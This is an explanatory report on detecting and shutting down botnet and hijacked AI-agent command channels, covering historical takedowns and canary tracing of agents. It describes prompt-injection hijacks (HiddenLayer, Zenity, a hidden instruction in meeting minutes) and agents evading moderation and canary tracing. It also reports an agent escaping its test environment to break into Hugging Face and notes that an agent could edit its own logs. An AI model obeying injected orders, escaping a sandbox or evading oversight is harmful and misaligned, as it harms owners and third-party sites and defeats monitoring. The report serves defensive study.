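A company that has approved an agent already knows it is there and wants to know whether someone else is controlling it. Methods for detecting botnets are poorly suited to this, partly because they treat regular contact with a server as suspicious, and an approved agent can make such contact in normal use.

BotSniffer included a test for programs that contact a server at regular intervals. It used autocorrelation, which compares a record of a computer's traffic with a copy of that record shifted in time. If a program contacts a server every ten minutes, the two match well when the shift is a multiple of ten minutes. The test caught laboratory bots that checked for orders every five seconds, every minute and every ten minutes, even when the researchers varied the timing by 10%. It missed a bot that waited a random time between checks.

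The same test flagged 52 websites in about five hours of normal traffic, including one that two computers kept checking for bus times. Gmail also checks for new messages at regular intervals. Gu and colleagues suggest adding such sites to a list of exceptions, which works for the bus site because nobody sends commands through it.

Exceptions are riskier for an OpenClaw agent. Its gateway continually polls Telegram for messages, and the agent contacts its model at every heartbeat. If an administrator exempts this traffic, the exemption also covers an intruder's Telegram messages to the agent. The owner's and intruder's orders reach the gateway over the same kind of connection, and the sender's account number is encrypted. When a researcher posed as Chris on Discord in *Agents of Chaos*, a monitor on the agent's network could not have read the name or user ID.

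An unfamiliar destination can be a better clue. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the altered task file made the agent visit the researchers' server at every heartbeat. Half-hourly activity was normal for OpenClaw, but the server was new. Agents that search the web often visit new sites, so one visit would prove little, but regular visits to an obscure address would be worth investigating. An attacker could avoid using an unfamiliar server by putting the orders on GitHub, as with the editable constitution that the agent Ash followed.

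BotSniffer's group test also can't be used on a single agent, because it compares machines with one another. BotMiner's definition of a botnet excludes machines that receive individual orders, and most agents do. A company with 50 agents could compare them, but their owners give them different work. If the company installed the same skill on all of them, they might contact the same website every morning for a legitimate reason. A worm like the one in the AgentWorm study might be easier to detect, since many agents could start fetching orders from the same address within a short time.

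### What other logs add

Suppose an agent reads the minutes of a residents' meeting, finds an instruction that a neighbour hid in them, and emails the file to that neighbour. Each record of the incident would contain a different part of it.

| Record | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Network monitor | Connections to Telegram, the model's provider and the email service, with times and sizes | The text, the program and the reason for the email |
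| Log on the computer | Which program opened the connections, and any commands it started | Why the model chose to send the email |
| Gateway transcript | The owner's request, the text of the minutes and the agent's decision to send the file | Anything that other programs did |
| Telegram's records | The owner's request and the agent's reply | The minutes and the email |
| Email provider's records | The message, the attachment and the recipient | The instruction that led to it |

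Only the gateway transcript would connect the email to the minutes. It would also be the easiest record for an intruder to destroy, because it is on the same machine as the agent, and an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to edit it. An owner who wants to rely on the transcript should copy it to another computer as the agent works. The transcript also contains private conversations, so a company that collects it from employees learns far more about them than it would from connection times.

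Logs on the computer are a compromise between the two. Canale and Soulis point out that Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record when a program starts, which server it contacts and, if the administrator turns this on, which domain names it looks up. A rule could then flag any program that looks up an AI service and starts a shell soon afterwards. Because Sysmon records continuously, the rule could catch agents that run too briefly for an hourly scan to detect, but Canale and Soulis did not test it. The rule would also flag many approved agents, because they normally start shells too.

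Network records become more useful when an attacker stops working through the agent. In the last step of Zenity's demonstration, the hijacked agent installed an ordinary remote-control program. The gateway transcript could show the installation but not what the attacker did afterwards, because the new program's traffic did not pass through the gateway. Its connections would still appear in the network records, which an intruder on the infected computer could not delete.

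## How are command channels shut down?

Cleaning one machine leaves the rest of a botnet working, so defenders try to remove something all the bots depend on, such as the account that posts the orders, the server that sends them or the domain name that points to the server. Police can also arrest the operator or delete the malware from the infected computers.

### Accounts, servers and operators

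Closing the account is usually the quickest method, because a platform can do it without going to court. Twitter, Jaiku and Tumblr suspended the accounts behind the 2009 Twitter botnet within a week of its discovery, but the malware stayed on the infected computers. Closing accounts also doesn't stop a relay that needs no account, such as the one Check Point built with Copilot and Grok.

Internet providers can shut down command channels by blocking a whole type of traffic. Botezatu (2008), in *Botnet*, reports that more and more providers restricted the ports IRC used, which permanently cut many botnets off from their operators. Operators then moved to web servers. The restrictions presumably also affected people who only wanted to chat.

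A hosting company can disconnect a command server, but some hosts protect criminal customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2010) alleged that servers at one such host, 3FN, controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs. In June 2009 a court ordered the companies that connected 3FN to the internet to stop serving it. The effect of removing a host can be temporary. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) recall in *Beheading Hydras* that spam fell by about two thirds after the host McColo went offline in 2008, then returned to normal as botnets moved elsewhere. Operators whose bots found the command server by domain name only had to point the name to a new server.

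An arrest removes the person who could rebuild the botnet, but police have to find that person first. An arrest also does little about code that other people already have, as with Agobot.

### How a sinkhole works

If the bots look up a domain name, defenders can take over the name and redirect the bots to a sinkhole:

1. Analysts take apart a captured bot, or run it on an isolated computer, and list the domain names it looks up.
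2. A court orders the companies that manage those names to hand over control, or the companies agree to do so.
3. The defenders change the DNS entries so that the names lead to their own server.
4. An infected computer looks up the usual name, gets the new address and connects to the sinkhole.
5. The sinkhole records the computer's IP address and the time, and passes on no orders from the operator.
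6. The defenders send these records to internet providers, which warn their customers.

A provider needs the timestamp to work out which customer had the address then. German authorities used this method against Avalanche, a set of servers that about 20 botnets shared. Prosecutors in Verden say internet providers used an analysis by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency to warn affected customers.

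Defenders have to keep control of every domain name the bots might use. Nadji and colleagues describe how the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a domain registrar to give their names back. Later versions of Conficker generated 50,000 names a day, and defenders had to arrange with registries around the world to register them all in advance. Even then, they couldn't send the infected computers a program to remove Conficker, because the computers accepted only orders signed by its operators.

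A sinkhole also receives data from strangers' computers. When the US government acted against the Kelihos botnet in 2017, the US Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2017) relied on laws that let courts stop ongoing fraud and illegal interception. The department applied separately for permission to record the addresses of computers that contacted the substitute servers.

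### Coreflood: an order to stop

Coreflood recorded what people typed on infected Windows computers, and its operators used this information to steal money. The US Department of Justice reported in *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* that Coreflood had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. Cutting off its servers would not have been enough, because Coreflood kept collecting information even when the servers did not respond.

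In April 2011, US authorities seized five command servers and 29 domain names used by the Coreflood botnet, under search warrants for the servers and a seizure warrant for the names. They also sued 13 unidentified people and obtained a temporary restraining order that allowed the government to run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States requested commands, a substitute server sent a command to stop running Coreflood.

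Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that the stop command worked because Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who had sent a command. The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, when Coreflood ran again, contacted the substitute server and received another order to stop. WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011) reports that the government promised to keep only the address, port, date and time of each connection. Owners could opt out of having Coreflood stopped.

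The US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily contacts from Coreflood-infected computers to the government's servers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad between 13 and 22 April. Computers abroad received no order to stop, so their decline probably happened because Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up with it. The FBI had also begun to notify victims, mostly in the United States.

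These percentages probably overstate how many computers were clean, because a computer restarted three times could make three contacts, while one that was off made none. Many office computers were probably off on the last day of the count, which was Good Friday. The benefit was clearer at one hospital network, where about 2,000 of the 14,000 computers had Coreflood. Because the malware had stopped running, the staff could investigate without rushing to prevent further data loss.

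Coreflood also had a command to uninstall itself. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), an FBI agent states that the bureau tested the command on deliberately infected computers and that it did not affect the user's files. The FBI used the command only with the owner's written consent. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims, none of whom reported problems. This figure counts commands, and one computer may have received several, although Krebs on Security (2011) describes it as 19,000 cleaned PCs.

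The FBI then asked to switch off its server, which needed constant monitoring. Coreflood would run again on any computer that still had it, but because the government controlled the domain names, the operators could not reach those computers or collect what the malware recorded. The FBI had still not identified the operators.

### Emotet: a false update

Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), FBI agent Blair Newman describes its three layers of servers. Each bot had a list of dozens of IP addresses, mostly of hacked web servers, rather than a few domain names that police could seize. It tried to contact the servers on its list about every 15 minutes. Those servers passed the traffic to machines the operators rented, which passed it to the control panels.

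In January 2021, police in several countries took over some of Emotet's rented servers. One police force replaced an Emotet update with its own file, which the bots downloaded as usual. The file changed their encryption keys and gave them a new list of servers, all under police control. These servers recorded the addresses of the infected computers but forwarded nothing.

US computers received the file too, so the FBI sought warrants under Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41(b)(6)(B), which lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts. Foreign police had placed the file, but Newman asked for a warrant as a precaution because a court might consider the FBI a partner in the operation. The warrant did not allow police to read the owners' communications.

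Police found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have had Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021. More than 45,000 of them seemed to be in the United States and still infected. By 19 February, only about 2,000 US computers, or roughly 4%, had received the police file. A computer had to be on and contact the right server to get it, and some of the 45,000 may no longer have been active. The FBI asked for another two weeks.

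The file also contained a timer. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that it was set to remove Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, and that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) led the removal. Slides by the Frankfurt prosecutors' office, under the name Bertram, specify that the file ended Emotet's processes and stopped it from restarting, but left the malware's own file on the computer in quarantine. Owners therefore still had evidence of the infection. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* adds that the police file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

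Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after a law enforcement operation interrupted it. Its operators didn't need their old bots to start again because, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers it already controlled. Researchers who tracked Emotet thought the new botnet was small and saw no active distribution, but *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports infected emails from 15 November. PortSwigger's *Malware-as-a-Service trailblazer finally zapped out of existence* mentions two arrests in Ukraine, but these evidently had not removed everyone who could run Emotet.

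### Qakbot: removal from the start

In August 2023 the FBI combined redirection and removal against Qakbot. The US Department of Justice (2023) applied for a warrant under the same rule as for Emotet. The FBI had gained access to Qakbot's servers and redirected the bots' traffic to its own servers. It then used them to send the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller.

The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that more than 700,000 computers appeared to have been infected, including over 200,000 in the United States. The uninstaller did not necessarily clean all of them. Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* cites an independent analysis in which the security company Secureworks observed the deletions.

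Uninstalling Qakbot could not undo earlier thefts. A criminal with a stolen password could still use it until the account's owner changed it. Investigators recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other login details. According to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Hacks QakBot, Quietly Removes Botnet Infections* (2023), they shared this data with Have I Been Pwned and a Dutch police website, where people can check whether their details have leaked.

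### Why partial takedowns fail

Nadji and colleagues built a tool, rza, to look for domain names that earlier takedowns had missed. It started with the names in a court order and used old DNS records to find the servers behind them. It then collected other names that had pointed to the same servers in the week before the takedown. Since harmless websites can share a server with criminals, the researchers made two narrower lists, one of names that known malware had looked up and one of names with a bad reputation score.

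They compared the traffic to each group of names with the traffic to the names in the takedown:

Improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the names rza found / median daily lookups of the names in the takedown

A ratio of 1 or less suggests the takedown covered the botnet well. A ratio of 10 means the names rza found received ten times as many lookups as those in the takedown, in which case many bots may still have been able to reach their operator.

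| Takedown | Names used by known malware | Names with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.91 | 5.69 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.82 | 18.96 |

The 3322.org operation was the least complete. A court gave Microsoft control of DNS for every name ending in 3322.org, and Microsoft redirected the names it considered malicious to a sinkhole. It missed many other malicious names, and its reliable DNS service then helped computers reach them.

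The bad-reputation ratios are less certain, because a low score does not prove that a name belonged to the botnet. Damballa, a security company that supplied much of the data, also had an interest in finding fault. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reports that Damballa's chief technology officer had publicly criticised other companies' takedowns.

Seizing every domain name that shared a server with the Zeus botnet could have cut off many unrelated websites, since only 3% of the names on the unfiltered list were probably malicious by the researchers' measure. Even the actual takedown interfered with another group's sinkhole, because nobody kept a central record of who was redirecting which names.

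Kelihos came back even though its takedown covered nearly all the domain names its malware used. Nadji and colleagues examined 168 samples from before the takedown and found a peer-to-peer backup channel, which may have helped the botnet recover. Dark Reading reports that after a later version, Kelihos.B, was taken down, a very similar botnet replaced it within a day.

Defenders can test for such backups before they act. Nadji and colleagues ran malware while making its domain names or servers appear to be gone, once for a fixed time and once for twice as long. If the malware tried many more addresses in the longer run, it was probably generating new names or searching for peers. Of 45 botnets active in April 2013, 25 had no backup, 17 had a fixed list of further names, two generated new names and one used a peer-to-peer network. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of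 the botnets through DNS alone. That would cut off the existing bots, but it would not stop an operator from infecting new machines.

### Should police change strangers' computers?

A mistake in an uninstaller can do more damage than a mistake in a sinkhole, because an uninstaller changes the computer itself, while a sinkhole only changes where its messages go. The owner usually hasn't agreed to either. Police cannot test an uninstaller on every combination of hardware and software, and some infected computers may be running hospital equipment. Deleting malware can also destroy evidence the owner needs to find out what the intruder did.

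Waiting for owners' permission to remove malware also gives it more time to do damage. Emotet disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks in 2017 and caused more than $1.4 million in losses. The FBI identified hundreds of organisations with Coreflood infections, but by June 2011 only 24 had consented to its removal. Requiring each owner's consent would have left most of the infected computers as they were.

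It can also be unclear who may authorise the change. *Emotet-Takedown*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, called the operation a great success but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that its actions needed legal review. A 2026 Bundestag bill would give federal police explicit powers to redirect traffic and to read, delete or change data on computers that pose a danger. The bill would settle part of the legal question for future operations, but not whether a particular removal program is safe.

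Nadji and colleagues object to the lack of oversight in private takedowns. The court orders they studied were initially secret, and the 3322.org order let Microsoft later add domain names it linked to malware. They propose using independent arbitrators, like those who settle trademark disputes over domain names. Arbitrators could work faster and more cheaply than courts, but a decision about a domain would not justify changing files on the computers that look up that domain.

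### Stopping an AI agent

An agent's owner can turn it off. If the owner is asleep or does not know that someone else controls the agent, other people may have to act, and their measures affect different parts of the system.

| Measure | Who can take it | What survives | Harm to an innocent owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the chat account | The platform | Other chat connections, heartbeats, scheduled jobs, altered files | Loses a way to reach the agent, including to tell it to stop |
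| Revoke the bot token | Whoever created the bot account, or the platform | Everything on the agent's machine, including the allowlist | Has to set up a new token |
| Revoke the model key | The key's owner or the company that supplies the model | Ordinary malware, scripts, any other model the agent can use | Every program that shares the key stops |
| Stop the gateway | The owner or whoever runs the machine | Altered files, tasks in the operating system, separate malware | All agents on the gateway stop, with their scheduled jobs |
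| Clean files and tasks | The owner or an administrator | Stolen data, copied passwords and keys, anything the cleaner overlooks | May lose the agent's memories and preferences |

In Zenity's demonstration, the attacker owned the bot account used for the new Telegram connection, so the employee could not have revoked its token. Telegram could have closed the account, but the altered persona file, the Windows task and the remote-control program would have remained. Cutting off the model would have made only the persona file harmless.

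After such an attack, an owner should disconnect the computer, stop the gateway and copy the transcripts before changing anything. The owner can then delete unfamiliar tasks and restore the agent's settings, allowlist and instruction files from a copy made before the attack. The owner should also replace any password or key the agent could read. If the attacker has installed ordinary malware, reinstalling the operating system is more reliable than looking for every changed file.

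A chat platform may see the messages an intruder sends through it, but not orders that an AI agent reads on a web page. A platform whose rules banned AI agents altogether could suspend a hijacked one without working out who controlled it, but it could also suspend harmless agents on the same grounds.

The agent sends both chat messages and web text to the model, so the company that supplies the model receives them. The company can also take milder steps than cancelling the key. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists warning the owner and slowing the agent down as alternatives to suspending or ending its access. If an agent has been hijacked, a warning may be enough, as long as it reaches the owner by a route the agent does not control. If the agent manages the owner's email, an intruder could make it delete the warning.

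Police could in theory imitate the Coreflood operation by putting a stop command on a page that hijacked agents read. But Coreflood's stop command had a fixed effect, while a model might ignore the text or abandon an unrelated task. The police would also be using indirect prompt injection on agents belonging to people who had done nothing wrong.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Before a model company can warn an agent's owner, someone has to identify the agent's model account. A website under attack can see the agent's requests but usually not the account, while the model company has the account's records but doesn't know which of its many sessions is attacking the website. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the attack to the account with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and send to its model.

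Suppose an agent keeps sending a shop false complaints. A body with authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference number in the shop's next reply and notes the time. It then asks model companies to search for that number in their logs from within a few minutes of that time. A company that finds the number can identify the account without showing the investigators anyone else's conversations. This works even if the agent doesn't obey the reply, as long as it passes the text to the model.

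Reference numbers worked in every test where the agent passed on the text unchanged. Some agents shorten web pages before the model sees them, so numbers in visible text survived better than those in hidden parts of a page. To avoid tracing, an owner could also remove anything that looked like a reference number or reword the whole message.

For such owners, the researchers hide the signal in the content's meaning or style. In their tests on conversations, they secretly chose five writing patterns from a list of 30, which gives 142,506 combinations, and a language model worked the five into the messages. A session counted as a match if a detector found at least three of them. An owner who didn't know which five were in use would have to suppress 28 of the 30 to be certain of avoiding a match.

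The table shows results with five hidden signals. In the web and hacking tests, a match required four of the five. In the targeted attack, the owner knew the full list of possible signals and rewrote any that appeared.

| Agent's activity | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
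| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious problem on a busy service. If 10,000 other conversations took place in the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong candidates along with the right one. Requiring six of nine signals to match cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong candidates, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore intend the result as a list for people to review. A company that suspended every match would cut off many innocent customers.

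Evasion also made the agents less useful. In a separate test with nine signals, targeted rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from conversations. A scammer's agent will be less convincing if it loses the victim's name or the sum being discussed. An owner could instead discard every conversation containing six or more of the possible signals, but would lose 84% of ordinary conversations.

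The researchers tested the method on artificial conversations rather than a model company's real logs, and they measured the false-match rate for hacking on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method cannot trace an agent whose model runs on the owner's computer, and it needs a model company that keeps logs and cooperates.

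Even a correct match may identify an account that doesn't belong to the person responsible. In Zenity's demonstration, the search would lead to the employee whose agent the attacker had taken over. That would help investigators stop the agent, but they would still need the gateway's transcript or Telegram's records to look for the attacker.

Two incidents from 2026 show why it matters to have a direct way to contact the right company. Chocron and colleagues describe one in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its test. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic which company to contact, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

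The other victim was a small German wiki. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits there over three months, about 170 to 200 a day, and evaded attempts to moderate them. A wiki can delete posts, block accounts or close its pages to new editors, but these measures don't turn off the agents, and closing the pages also shuts out new human editors. To turn off the agents, the site needs their operator or model supplier to intervene.

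Because the agents kept returning to the same site, a canary could have worked well. The wiki could have put a unique reference number on a page the agents often read and recorded when they opened it. An authorised investigator could then have asked OpenAI and other model companies to search their logs for that moment. A small site would still need an investigator willing to take up its complaint and a company willing to answer before the agents made a few thousand more edits.
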